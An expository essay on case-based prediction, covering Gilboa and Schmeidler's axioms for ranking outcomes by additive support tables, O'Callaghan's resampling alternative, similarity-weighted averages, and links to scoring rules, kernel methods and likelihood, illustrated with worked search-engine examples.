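# Ranking possible outcomes by past cases: resampling, similarity and the limits of case-based prediction

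## Ranking possible outcomes from past cases

Case-based prediction means judging which of several possible outcomes is most plausible from how more or less similar past cases turned out. A homeowner estimates the price of her house from what other houses sold for, a lawyer estimates a client's chances from earlier rulings, and a doctor judges the prospects of an operation from how earlier patients fared. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) uses these examples to show that past cases matter but none exactly repeats the present one, so counting how often each outcome occurred does not settle the answer.

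Economists and decision theorists have studied this everyday practice formally. They suppose that a predictor can rank the possible outcomes given any collection of past cases, and they ask when one fixed table of numbers could have produced all of the rankings.

### Eventualities, cases and databases

*Second-Order Inductive Inference* (O'Callaghan, 2019) uses the running example of a search engine that ranks web pages based on past searches and the clicks that followed. The engine is stylised, and real ones may work differently, but it gives every term a concrete meaning.

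An *eventuality* is a possible outcome or answer that the predictor ranks. For the engine, an eventuality is a statement such as "page A is the page this user wants". A *case* is one remembered observation, here an earlier search and the click that followed. A *database* is a finite collection of cases. Given a database, the predictor produces a *ranking*, an ordering of the eventualities from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The ranking contains no probabilities and does not show how much more plausible the top page is than the next one.

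The theory also requires that the predictor be able to rank the pages using any other database she could build from her cases by leaving some out and repeating others. This is called *resampling*, and it is related to the bootstrap in statistics. O'Callaghan describes two extremes. Past cases may be so alike that every resample leads to the same ranking, or so varied that every possible ranking results from some resample. Most predictors presumably fall in between.

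### Why a database is just a list of counts

Two cases belong to the same *case type* if adding one to any database that contains neither always produces the same ranking as adding the other. Because only the effect on rankings matters, two searches with quite different wording can belong to one type. Searches with identical wording belong to different types if the users clicked on different pages and those clicks affect the ranking differently.

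Two databases that each contain three cases of type 1 and two of type 2 produce the same ranking. Replacing the cases in the first database, one at a time, with cases of the same type from the second turns one database into the other, and no replacement changes the ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on how many cases there are of each type, so the pair (3, 2) is enough to determine the ranking from either database.

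The translation works in the other direction only if every list of counts corresponds to some database, so O'Callaghan assumes an unlimited supply of cases of each type, most of them hypothetical. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002), in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, start from counts, so they need no translation. Their "memory" is a record of how many times each known case occurs.

This approach ignores the order in which the cases arrived. If last week's click and a click from five years ago belong to the same type, they count equally. A predictor who thinks age matters has to include it in the description of the case, so that old and new clicks fall into different types. O'Callaghan handles the same issue in a bond-market example by dividing past market data into blocks of time chosen so that their order makes no difference.

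### Three pages and two case types

Suppose a user types "crane". Page A is about construction machinery, page C is about the bird, and page B briefly covers both. Each past search is a case of type 1 if the user turned out to want the machine, or type 2 if the user turned out to want the bird. A *support table* contains a number for each combination of eventuality and case type, and an eventuality's *score* is the sum of its numbers over all the cases in the database. With *a* cases of type 1 and *b* cases of type 2, the scores are as follows.

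| Page | Support from each type 1 case | Support from each type 2 case | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3a |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2a + b |
| C | 1 | 4 | a + 4b |

Two pages swap places where their scores are equal. A and B tie when 3a = 2a + b, which gives a = b. A and C tie when 3a = a + 4b, which gives a = 2b. B and C tie when 2a + b = a + 4b, which gives a = 3b. Doubling both counts doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratio of a to b matters. The three ties split the possible ratios into four ranges.

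| Ratio of a to b | Order, best first | Example (a, b) | Scores of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | C, B, A | (1, 2) | 3, 4, 9 |
| Between 1 and 2 | C, A, B | (3, 2) | 9, 8, 11 |
| Between 2 and 3 | A, C, B | (5, 2) | 15, 12, 13 |
| Above 3 | A, B, C | (4, 1) | 12, 9, 8 |

Three pages have six strict orders (orders without ties), but only four of them ever occur. The missing ones are B, A, C and B, C, A, so page B never comes first. B beats A only if a < b and beats C only if a > 3b, and no database satisfies both. We can also see this from the rows. Those of A and C average (2, 2), and B's is (2, 1), so B never scores above the average of its rivals, and at least one of them always scores higher than B. Collecting more data of the same two types therefore can't put B first.

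The limit of four holds for any numbers. With two case types, each pair of pages can swap order at one ratio at most. Three pages make three pairs, so there are at most three such ratios, which divide the range into at most four stretches. O'Callaghan gives an example of this kind, in which three lines divide the quadrant of possible counts into four regions. He then uses it to prove a lower bound on experience. A predictor whose databases produce all six orders of three eventualities must have at least three case types, and one whose databases produce all 24 orders of four must have at least four.

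Which orders are missing depends on the table. If B's support from type 2 cases rises from 1 to 3, B comes first whenever the ratio lies between 1 and 3, and it never comes last. There are still only four orders.

Adding a third case type to the original table can remove the limit. Suppose some users wanted a page listing both meanings, and each such case adds 2 to B and nothing to A or C. With counts (3, 1, 2), A, B and C score 9, 11 and 7, so the order is B, A, C. With counts (1, 1, 2), they score 3, 7 and 5, so the order is B, C, A. These are the two missing orders, and databases with no cases of the third type can still produce the other four.

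Someone who sees the engine's rankings for every pair of counts, but not the table, can use the swap points at ratios 1, 2 and 3 to work out the differences between the pages' support numbers, up to a common scale.

### Similarity weighting in plain words

The simplest way to get support numbers is to count past cases. If each past click adds one point to the page the user chose and nothing to the others, a page's score is its number of clicks, and the engine ranks by popularity. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that ranking by frequency is a special case of their model, the natural one for repeated rolls of the same die.

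Counting treats every past case as equally relevant. A *similarity function* relaxes this assumption by setting how much weight each past case gets in the present problem. If the new query is "crane rental", a past search for "crane hire" would get a lot of weight and one for "crane migration" very little.

The idea is easiest to follow with a number to predict. Suppose the homeowner knows of three sales. A house very like hers went for 400,000 and gets weight 1. A less similar one went for 300,000 and gets weight 0.5, and a mansion across town went for 700,000 and gets weight 0.1. Multiply each price by its weight, add up, and divide by the total weight: 620,000 divided by 1.6 is 387,500. The plain average of the three prices is about 467,000, because it lets the mansion count as much as the near-twin. Gilboa and colleagues write the general rule as

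$$\bar{Y}_p = \frac{\sum_i s(X_i, X_p)\, Y_i}{\sum_i s(X_i, X_p)}$$

where $X_p$ describes the new house, $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the description and price of past house $i$, and $s$ is the similarity function. The predictor then ranks possible prices by how close they are to this average. If $s$ is the same for every house, the rule gives the plain average. If $s$ is 1 for houses with identical descriptions and 0 for all others, it gives the average over exact matches only. Most sensible similarity functions lie between these extremes, and the formula does not say which one to pick.

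The rule also cannot follow a trend, as the same paper points out. If a quantity has taken the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, most people would expect 5 next, but a weighted average of past values can never exceed 4, whatever the weights. Someone who notices the trend has formed a small theory about the data, and Gilboa and colleagues accept that people who reason this way are unlikely to follow their rule.

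A support table is more general than a similarity-weighted count of clicks. In the "crane" example, one past case gives some support to all three pages, in different amounts, whereas a weighted click count would include support only for the page the user chose.

### Where the question came from

The philosophical starting point is David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), which summed up all reasoning from experience in one line: "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." Hume also saw that similarity is not enough. Nothing is so alike as eggs, he remarked, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, and it takes a long run of uniform experience to make people confident. He had thus identified both ingredients of a score, how similar the cases are and how many there are.

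Psychologists later described the role of similarity mathematically. According to Roger Shepard's law of generalization, the tendency to extend a behaviour from a known thing to a new one falls exponentially as the two seem less alike (Poth, 2023, *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*). From the 1950s on, statisticians developed kernel methods, which estimate an unknown quantity by giving nearby observations more weight than distant ones. In the 1980s, Roger Schank and his students at Yale built "case-based reasoning" systems, AI programs that retrieve an old problem resembling the new one and adapt its solution.

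The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler drew on Schank's work to build a theory of decision. Their *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1992) broke with standard expected utility theory by assuming neither probabilities nor a list of possible states of the world. In the published version (1995), they evaluate each act by adding up its payoffs in past cases, each weighted by that case's similarity to the present problem. *Inductive Inference* (2003) moves from choice to prediction and gives consistency conditions on a predictor's rankings that guarantee a support table exists.

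### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether the support from separate cases can be added together. A support table implies that a case contributes the same amount whatever other cases accompany it. But suppose we want to predict whether John will like restaurant x better than y, and the only direct evidence is that Mary did. Her preference favours x, until a second set of cases, none of them about x or y, shows that she and John nearly always disagree. Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves raised this example, which challenges the *combination axiom*, the condition that if two separate databases each rank one eventuality above another, the combined database does too.

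The example also shows a predictor learning from the cases whether Mary is a good guide to John. Some theorists therefore hold that *second-order induction*, learning which features make cases similar, should be central to the theory, and that a fixed similarity function at best describes a predictor's similarity judgments at one moment.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's result requires the *diversity axiom*, which says that for any four eventualities, some database must produce each possible strict order. The engine with two case types falls well short of this. O'Callaghan requires much less variety and replaces the axiom with *prudence*, which means the predictor must be able to accommodate a new type of case without revising its current rankings, losing variety or creating cycles (A above B, B above C, C above A).

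Others doubt that a predictor should always have a complete ranking. *Inductive inference with incompleteness* (2022) models an evaluator who considers several weightings of the data and ranks one outcome above another only when all of them agree. Suppose she considers both versions of the "crane" table, with B's support from type 2 cases at 1 in one and 3 in the other, and the database is (3, 2). She ranks C above A because C is ahead of A in both versions, but she cannot rank B against A or C because B comes last in one version and first in the other.

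Gilboa, in *A Unified Model of Inductive Reasoning*, contrasts the case-based reasoner with the Bayesian, who starts with a set of possible states of the world and a probability for each, and rules states out as observations come in. *Dynamics of inductive inference in a unified framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) treats both, along with reasoning by general rules, as special cases of one model. A related dispute is how far remembered payoffs can guide choice without probabilities. Whether people or working search engines do anything like this is an empirical question that the axioms don't settle.

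## The view that each past case adds a fixed amount of support

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Inductive Inference* (*Econometrica*, 2003) gives the standard answer to when a family of rankings comes from one support table. They take the rankings as given and assume no probabilities, no similarity function and no link between what a case is about and what an eventuality is about. They place four axioms on how rankings from different databases fit together and prove that a predictor who satisfies all four ranks as if she were adding up fixed numbers, one per case.

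A database $I$ is recorded as a list of counts, where $I(c)$ is the number of cases of type $c$. The database $I+J$ combines $I$ and $J$, and $kI$ is $k$ copies of $I$. The expression $x \succsim_I y$ means that, given $I$, the predictor finds $x$ at least as plausible as $y$. The symbol $\succ_I$ means strictly more plausible, and $\sim_I$ means equally plausible.

### The four axioms

The *order* axiom requires $\succsim_I$ to be complete and transitive for every $I$. Completeness means that for any $x$ and $y$, the predictor ranks one above the other or declares a tie, and so cannot decline to compare them. Transitivity means that if $x \succsim_I y$ and $y \succsim_I z$, then $x \succsim_I z$, which rules out cycles.

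Completeness is a demanding condition because it requires a ranking of the eventualities even when the database contains only one case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women overall but a lower one in almost every department. Suppose the eventualities are "the university favours men" and "the university favours women", and each case is one applicant. A single admitted woman gives no sensible ranking of the two, since both are claims about rates in whole groups. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore redefine a case as a pair of applicants to the same department, one admitted and one rejected, who are alike except for their sex, so that each case bears directly on the question. They conclude that the model fits only problems in which every case is relevant to every eventuality.

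The *combination* axiom links different databases:

$$\text{if } x \succsim_I y \text{ and } x \succsim_J y, \text{ then } x \succsim_{I+J} y,$$

and if one of the two rankings is strict, so is the ranking from $I+J$. It follows that copying a whole database changes nothing, because we can combine $I$ with itself as often as we like. The axiom excludes learning from the way cases occur together. A doctor breaks it if she blames a common disease for either of two symptoms alone but a rare disease when both appear.

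Under the *Archimedean* axiom, if $x \succ_I y$, then for every database $J$ there is a whole number $l$ such that $x \succ_{lI+J} y$. In other words, enough copies of any evidence that favours $x$ will outweigh whatever evidence favours $y$. This excludes a lawyer who looks at supreme court rulings first and uses lower-court rulings only to break ties, since no number of lower-court rulings can outweigh one supreme court ruling. It also excludes outright refutation, where one observation gives a theory probability zero and no later evidence can raise it.

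If $I$ is the empty database, adding copies of it to $J$ leaves $J$ unchanged. So if $x$ starts out strictly ahead of $y$, the axiom also puts $x$ ahead of $y$ for every $J$. A predictor whose ranking of $x$ and $y$ ever changes must therefore start with the two tied.

The *diversity* axiom requires that for every list of four distinct eventualities $x, y, z, w$ there is some $I$ with $x \succ_I y \succ_I z \succ_I w$. The list can be in any order, so all 24 strict orders of the four must occur. If there are fewer than four eventualities in total, every strict order of them must occur. This excludes any eventuality that follows logically from another, because "the user wants page A or page B" can never be less plausible than "the user wants page A". It also excludes some ordinary statistical problems. For example, suppose three theories give a coin a probability of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.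 Mostly heads favours 0.8, mostly tails favours 0.2, and an even mixture favours 0.5. The 0.5 theory never ranks last, so two of the six orders are missing.

The order, combination and Archimedean axioms are meant as marks of consistent reasoning. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a close variant of the diversity axiom as a richness condition that the proof needs, and they do not claim that a sensible reasoner ought to satisfy it. Whether a predictor satisfies it depends on which cases she happens to have seen.

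### The theorem

The four axioms hold if and only if there is a table of numbers $v(x,c)$, one for each eventuality and case type, such that for every database $I$ and all $x$ and $y$

$$x \succsim_I y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_c I(c)\,v(x,c) \;\ge\; \sum_c I(c)\,v(y,c),$$

and the table is *diversified*. A table is diversified if no row $x$ has three other rows $y, z, w$ and three numbers with $\lambda+\mu+\theta=1$ for which

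$$v(x,c) \le \lambda v(y,c) + \mu v(z,c) + \theta v(w,c) \quad\text{for every } c.$$

The same must hold for combinations of fewer than three rows. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\theta$ may be negative, as long as they add up to one.

In the two-type "crane" table, the average of the rows for A and C dominates B's row, meaning that it is at least as large in every column, so B could never come first. When B's row became (2, 3), B could never come last, because of a combination with a negative weight. Twice B's row minus C's row of (1, 4) is (3, 2), which dominates A's row of (3, 0). This excludes the order A, C, B.

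The same thing happens whenever a row is dominated. If $x$'s row is dominated, the missing order is the one that puts $x$ first and ranks the other eventualities from smallest weight to largest. In that order, the weighted combination gives more weight to lower scores, so it can't exceed the plain average of the others, and $x$ can't be strictly ahead of all of them. The three-type version of the engine produces all six orders, so its table is diversified.

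One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Scores are ordinary numbers, so rankings by score are complete and transitive, adding two inequalities gives combination, and a large enough multiple of any positive lead exceeds a fixed deficit. Every support table therefore satisfies these three axioms. Some support tables, such as the two-type engine, violate diversity, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The hard half is deriving the numbers from the rankings.

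### How much of the table the rankings determine

Two tables $v$ and $u$ produce the same rankings exactly when $u = \lambda v + \beta$, where $\lambda$ is a single positive number and $\beta$ adds the same constant to every entry in a column, though the constant may differ between columns. Adding 5 to a column gives every page 5 more points per case of that type, so no comparison changes. Here is the original three-type table beside a copy made by doubling every entry and then subtracting 6, 8 and 4 from the columns.

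| Page | Original table | Transformed table | Scores at (3, 1, 2), original | Scores at (3, 1, 2), transformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 0, 0 | 0, −8, −4 | 9 | −16 |
| B | 2, 1, 2 | −2, −6, 0 | 11 | −12 |
| C | 1, 4, 0 | −4, 0, −4 | 7 | −20 |

Both versions give the order B, A, C, and they agree on the order for every other database too. The sign of an entry therefore has no meaning, and neither does zero. We can't say that a search supports page A in absolute terms, only that it supports A over C by more or less than some other search does. Every valid table must have the same rate at which one type of case offsets another. A type 1 search moves A ahead of C by 2, and a type 2 search moves C ahead of A by 4, so one search for the bird offsets two for the machine. Rescaling one column on its own would change that rate.

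Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest using the theorem to infer, from a person's "at least as plausible as" judgments, how relevant she thinks each past case is, without asking her for a number.

### Why the boundaries fit together

The proof is geometric, and O'Callaghan retells it using the mathematics of flat surfaces that divide a space. Each database is represented by a point whose coordinates are its counts of each case type. With two case types, the points lie in the positive quadrant of a plane, and with more types, in its higher-dimensional counterpart. Combining copies of a database doesn't change the ranking, so only a point's direction from the origin matters. We can therefore give rankings to fractional points too. For example, (1/2, 1/3) gets the same ranking as (3, 2).

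For any two outcomes $x$ and $y$, combination implies that a blend of two databases that favour $x$ also favours $x$. The databases that favour $x$ therefore form a convex region, and so do those that favour $y$. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and it runs through the origin because scaling a database does not change its ranking. The Archimedean axiom ensures that a strict ranking survives a small enough change in the mix of cases, so the points on the boundary are ties. No ties occur elsewhere, because a database strictly on $x$'s side is a blend of one that favours $x$ and one that does not favour $y$, and combination then makes the preference for $x$ strict.

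We can describe the boundary by numbers $d_{xy}(c)$, one per case type, which measure how far a case of type $c$ favours $x$ over $y$. The boundary is where $\sum_c I(c)\,d_{xy}(c)=0$. The numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. In the two-type engine, for example, the list for A against B can be (1, −1) or (10, −10).

So every pair of eventualities now has its own list. A support table exists only if we can choose the multiples so that the lists add up:

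$$d_{xy} + d_{yz} = d_{xz}\quad\text{for all } x, y, z.$$

O'Callaghan calls this the Jacobi identity. For three eventualities it follows from transitivity. Wherever $x$ ties with $y$ and $y$ ties with $z$, $x$ must tie with $z$, so the boundary between $x$ and $z$ contains every point where the other two boundaries meet. Diversity guarantees that those two boundaries meet among the positive points, where the databases lie. By linear algebra, $d_{xz}$ is then a linear combination of $d_{xy}$ and $d_{yz}$. Transitivity makes both coefficients positive, and we can rescale to make them equal to 1.

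A fourth eventuality $w$ brings a new difficulty, since each triple has its own preferred scaling and these might conflict. Choose scales so that $d_{xy}+d_{yz}=d_{xz}$ and $d_{yz}+d_{zw}=d_{yw}$. The two remaining triples express $d_{xw}$ in two ways:

$$d_{xw} = p\,d_{xy} + q\,(d_{yz}+d_{zw}) = r\,(d_{xy}+d_{yz}) + s\,d_{zw}.$$

If the lists $d_{xy}$, $d_{yz}$ and $d_{zw}$ are linearly independent, their coefficients on the two sides must match, so $p=r$, $q=r$ and $q=s$. All four coefficients are therefore equal, and dividing $d_{xw}$ by their common value makes the lists add up.

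The proof that $d_{xy}$, $d_{yz}$ and $d_{zw}$ are linearly independent uses diversity over four eventualities. Suppose $\alpha d_{xy}+\beta d_{yz}+\gamma d_{zw}$ were zero with at least one nonzero coefficient. Some strict order of the four eventualities puts $x$ above $y$ if $\alpha$ is positive and below if it is negative, and orders $y,z$ and $z,w$ in the same way by the signs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. By diversity, some database produces that order. At this database every term with a nonzero coefficient is positive, so the sum can't be zero.

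The remaining step is routine. One reference eventuality has a row of zeros in a table, and every other eventuality $x$ has as its row the list that compares it with the reference. The difference between any two rows is then the list for that pair, so the table reproduces every ranking.

Without diversity, the last steps can fail. Suppose an engine ranks four pages, P, Q, R and S, using two types of case. For each pair, the page named first ranks higher when the ratio of type 1 to type 2 cases is above the number shown.

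| Pair | P, Q | P, R | Q, R | P, S | Q, S | R, S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Every database gives a complete ranking with no cycles, and combination and the Archimedean axiom hold because each pair has one straight boundary. But no support table fits all these rankings. Suppose each neighbouring pair's list is scaled so that a type 1 case counts as 1. P and R swap at 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, so a table would have to give the P–Q and Q–R lists equal weight. Q and S swap at 3, halfway between 2 and 4, so the Q–R and R–S lists would need equal weight too. P and S would then have to swap at 7/3, the average of 1, 2 and 4, but they swap at 2.5. At the database (12, 5), any table that fits the other five pairs ranks P above S, while the engine ranks S above P. With two case types, three lists can't be independent, and only seven of the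 24 possible orders occur.

### The same theorem about votes

Voting theorists had reached a closely related result decades earlier. A *scoring rule* is a voting system in which each ballot gives points to the candidates and the highest total wins. A plurality ballot gives one point to one candidate, and a Borda ballot with three candidates gives them two, one and zero points. H. Peyton Young's 1975 theorem identifies scoring rules by a few abstract properties. The most important is reinforcement, which means that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also wins when the districts merge, and nobody who lost to her in either district can tie with her.

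Reinforcement is almost the same as the combination axiom, with ballots in place of cases and candidates in place of eventualities. Ranking pages by clicks is plurality voting by past users. The crane table is a less usual kind of election, in which the ballot of someone looking for a machine gives 3 points to A, 2 to B and 1 to C.

Young assumed that each ballot ranks the candidates, but past cases are not rankings. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, allowed any finite set of possible ballots. His proof also begins by separating pairs of candidates with flat boundaries. He then merges the pairwise lists into one table using neutrality, the requirement that for any relabelling of the candidates there is a relabelling of the ballots under which the rule works as before. Myerson shows that a voting rule that meets his other conditions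 but lacks neutrality still has a balance function for each pair of candidates, though these functions need not come from a single set of scores. The example of pages P to S has the same problem.

Neutrality is natural for candidates, who have a claim to equal treatment, but much less natural for prediction, since swapping two outcomes in a doctor's records might not leave an equally sensible body of evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler use diversity instead, which doesn't treat any eventualities as symmetric but requires a great deal of data.

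Young's 1975 theorem also differs in output, since it concerns the choice of winners and the predictor ranks every outcome. His 1974 theorem concerns full rankings and is closer in that respect. *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*, a survey that builds on Young's work, cites a 1998 count of more than forty characterisations of scoring rules in voting, statistics and the theory of tournaments.

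### Familiar statistical methods as support tables

Several standard methods turn out to be support tables with particular numbers in them. The simplest after counting is *kernel density estimation*, which judges how likely each value of a quantity is by how many past observations lie near it. A kernel $k(x,c)$ is a function that is large when $x$ is close to the observation $c$ and small when it is far away. The estimated density at $x$ from $n$ observations is

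$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,c_i).$$

Dividing by $n$ doesn't change the ranking of values, so ranking them by estimated density is the same as using a table with $v(x,c)=k(x,c)$. Suppose the past values are 2, 3 and 9, and the kernel is 3 minus the distance between two values, or zero if they are more than 3 apart. The value 2 scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 and the value 9 scores 3, although each has come up once. In practice, statisticians usually narrow the kernel as data accumulate. When every count doubles, the narrower kernel can change the ranking, which violates combination, so the theorem covers only kernels of fixed width.

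*Kernel classification* assigns a new item to one of several classes. Each past case is now a pair, a description $t_i$ and the class $a_i$ it turned out to belong to. For a new item with description $t$, set

$$v(a,(t_i,a_i)) = \begin{cases} s(t,t_i) & \text{if } a_i=a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A class's score is the total similarity of its past members to the new item. Suppose a user types "crane rental", and the search engine has records of two searches for "crane hire" that ended on the machinery page and five for "crane migration" that ended on the bird page. If "crane hire" has a similarity of 0.9 to the new search and "crane migration" 0.1, the machinery page scores 1.8 and the bird page 0.5. Counting clicks would instead put the bird page first, by five to two. *Case-Based Predictions* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2012) uses the connection between these similarity sums and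 kernel methods to develop a general approach to prediction, classification and statistical learning.

A third reading changes what the rows stand for. Let the eventualities be theories and the cases be observations, and put

$$v(a,c)=\log \Pr(c \mid a),$$

the logarithm of the probability that theory $a$ gives to observation $c$. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a theory's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the data, if the observations are independent. Statisticians call this its log-likelihood. Take a theory that a coin is fair and another that it lands heads 80% of the time. Each head gives the second theory a lead of log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about 0.47, and each tail costs it log 0.5 − log 0.2, or about 0.92. After seven heads and three tails it is ahead by about 0.54. After six heads and four tails it is behind.

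The argument also works in reverse. Subtracting a large enough constant from each column of any finite, diversified table makes every entry negative, and Gilboa and Schmeidler read the results as logarithms of conditional probabilities. The probabilities for one theory need not add up to one across the case types, but we can assign the remainder to observations that are not in the table. A person who ranks theories according to the axioms therefore behaves as if she had a statistical model, even if she has never thought about probability. But when a real statistical model is available, as for a coin, the axioms don't guarantee that her numbers match it. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare this with Leonard Savage's theorem on subjective probability, where a gambler's choices reveal some probabilities for a roulette wheel but not necessarily the correct ones.

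Ranking theories by likelihood alone has a well-known fault, because an elaborate theory can fit any data perfectly. People also care about simplicity, but the 2003 axioms leave no room for it because they require a tie when the database is empty. Suppose we give the fair coin a head start of 1 for being simpler. After seven heads and three tails it still leads, because the biased coin gains only 0.54. The fair coin also leads on a second batch with the same result, taken alone. But on the two batches together the biased coin gains 1.08, so the fair coin loses. This violates the combination axiom, though the ranking is quite reasonable.

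The 2010 paper replaces combination with a weaker axiom called recombination. If the same total data can be split into $I$ and $J$ or into $K$ and $L$, the predictor may not favour $a$ in both parts of one split and strictly favour $b$ in both parts of the other. Together with adjusted versions of the other axioms and a further richness condition, under which some continuation of any database makes any three theories tie, this gives the score

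$$w(a) + \sum_c I(c)\,v(a,c).$$

The constant $w(a)$ measures the simplicity of the theory or any other initial bias towards it. The Akaike criterion, which subtracts a penalty for each parameter in a model, has this form, and so do criteria based on the length of a theory's shortest description. The Schwarz criterion does not, because its penalty grows with the number of observations. Ranking theories by posterior probability also has this form, with $w(a)$ as the logarithm of the prior probability. But the rankings don't determine the prior, since multiplying every $w$ and every $v$ by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged.

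### From rankings to probabilities

A ranking of eventualities doesn't give their probabilities, but ranking events, meaning sets of possible outcomes such as "the die shows an even number", gets closer. The diversity condition then has to be weakened, because an event can't be less plausible than another event it contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler apply it only to events that do not contain one another and only to orders that some probability distribution could produce. They add a condition due to Bruno de Finetti, that if $C$ overlaps with neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A$ is at least as plausible as $B$ exactly when $A$-or-$C$ is at least as plausible as $B$-or-$C$. If there are at least five basic outcomes, the support that a case gives to an event is then the sum of the support it gives to the event's separate parts.

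These numbers still need not be probabilities, since some can be negative. When the past cases are earlier occurrences of the same outcomes, two more assumptions lead to ranking events by their observed frequencies. The first is that the names of the outcomes do not matter, and the second is that including an outcome that has never occurred does not make an event more plausible.

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, take a more direct route and start with a predictor who states a probability for each outcome given each database. They assume that the order of the cases makes no difference, and that the probabilities from two joined databases lie strictly between those from each one, in the sense that

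$$p(D \circ E) = \lambda\,p(D) + (1-\lambda)\,p(E)\quad\text{for some } \lambda \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $D \circ E$ is $D$ followed by $E$. They call this second assumption concatenation. Suppose a doctor's first set of records gives a patient probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for full recovery, partial recovery and no recovery, and a second set gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With both sets she may arrive at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She may not move the chance of partial recovery away from 0.3, because both sets agree on it.

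Provided the predictor's probabilities don't all lie on one straight line, these assumptions hold exactly when

$$p(D) = \frac{\sum_j s(c_j)\,\hat p(c_j)}{\sum_j s(c_j)},$$

where $\hat p(c_j)$ is the set of probabilities she would state after seeing case $c_j$ alone and $s(c_j)$ is a positive weight. The $\hat p$ are unique, and the $s$ are unique up to a common multiple. It is easy to see how the weights come out of her answers. If one case of type $c$ and one of type $d$ together leave her three quarters of the way from $\hat p(d)$ to $\hat p(c)$, then $c$ has three times the weight of $d$. The proof has to show that weights found in this way agree across all databases, and it does so by drawing lines in a triangle. Concatenation sends straight lines to straight lines, so once the corners and the centre of the triangle are fixed, the intersections of lines between them are fixed too. Repeating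 the construction fills the triangle with ever smaller triangles.

The straight-line proviso excludes problems with only two outcomes. In those problems a belief is a single number, and concatenation only requires the number for two sets of cases combined to lie between the numbers for each set alone. Any increasing function of a weighted average meets this requirement, so concatenation doesn't imply that the belief is the weighted average itself.

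Billot and colleagues need two further assumptions to get from this formula to a similarity-weighted count of outcomes. An outcome absent from the database must get probability zero, and renaming the outcomes throughout the database must change only their names in the answer. The resulting rule is the one from the house-price example, applied to frequencies. Under further conditions from a companion paper, similarity falls exponentially with distance, the same shape that Shepard found in psychology.

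Within one database every outcome has the same denominator, so ranking outcomes by $p(D)$ is the same as using a support table with $v(\omega,c)=s(c)\,\hat p_\omega(c)$, where $\omega$ is an outcome. The formula also gives how much more probable one outcome is than another. As a result, a doctor with a single record of a recovery must declare recovery certain for every future patient. Billot and colleagues accept that this is extreme and intend the rule for databases that are large, but not large enough to contain many exact matches. They also expect concatenation to fail when people learn the similarity function from the data, or when they first estimate a coin's bias and then deduce the chances of several future tosses.

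### When no single table is right

All these results assume that the predictor has one settled view of how much each case matters. In *Inductive inference with incompleteness*, Alon, Bavly and Gayer drop the completeness part of the order axiom, arguing that the same records can have several reasonable interpretations. Their evaluator ranks two outcomes only when all of these interpretations agree on the ranking.

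The two versions of the crane table set B's support from a type 2 search at 1 and at 3. With $a$ cases of type 1 and $b$ of type 2, A ranks above B in both versions when $a > 3b$ and below B in both when $a < b$. When $a/b$ is between 1 and 3, the order depends on the version, so the flat boundary between A and B widens into a wedge of databases for which their order is undecided. The same wedge separates B and C, while A and C still swap places at exactly $a/b = 2$.

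Much of the additive structure survives. If $x$ ranks ahead in every version given $I$ and given $J$, it also does given $I+J$, and the ranking on which all versions agree is transitive. But more data may not bring a decision. The evaluator who can't place B at (3, 2) can't place it at (300, 200) either, because the ratio is still 1.5. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this doubt doesn't shrink as cases accumulate in the same ratio. To decide, she needs a different mix of cases or a reason to drop one of the two tables.

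## The view that a predictor should prepare for new kinds of case

The diversity axiom requires experience that a predictor may not have, and Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves wrote in 2010 that weaker or alternative richness conditions leading to the same kind of score would be of interest. O'Callaghan offers such a condition. His predictor needs far less experience, but she must also check, before any new kind of case turns up, that her way of ranking could accommodate it. He posted the paper in April 2019 and last revised it in March 2021. As of June 2026, the economics catalogue IDEAS listed no journal version.

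### How many case types full diversity needs

A result about voters shows how much experience the diversity axiom requires. Suppose each voter is a point in space and ranks the candidates by how close they are to her. I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman worked out how many different rankings such voters can have, and *Perpendicular dissections of space* (2010) gives a new and more general proof. With $n$ candidates in a space of $d$ dimensions, the largest possible number of strict rankings is

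$$|s(n,n)| + |s(n,n-1)| + \dots + |s(n,n-d)|,$$

where $|s(n,k)|$ is the number of permutations of $n$ objects that have $k$ cycles. For four candidates these numbers are 1, 6, 11 and 6.

The same count applies to support tables. Only the proportions of the case types affect a ranking, and the proportions of $T$ types add up to 1, so they vary in $T-1$ dimensions. Each pair of eventualities ties along a flat boundary, just as the points equally far from two candidates form a flat boundary.

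| Case types | Most strict orders of three eventualities | Most strict orders of four eventualities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

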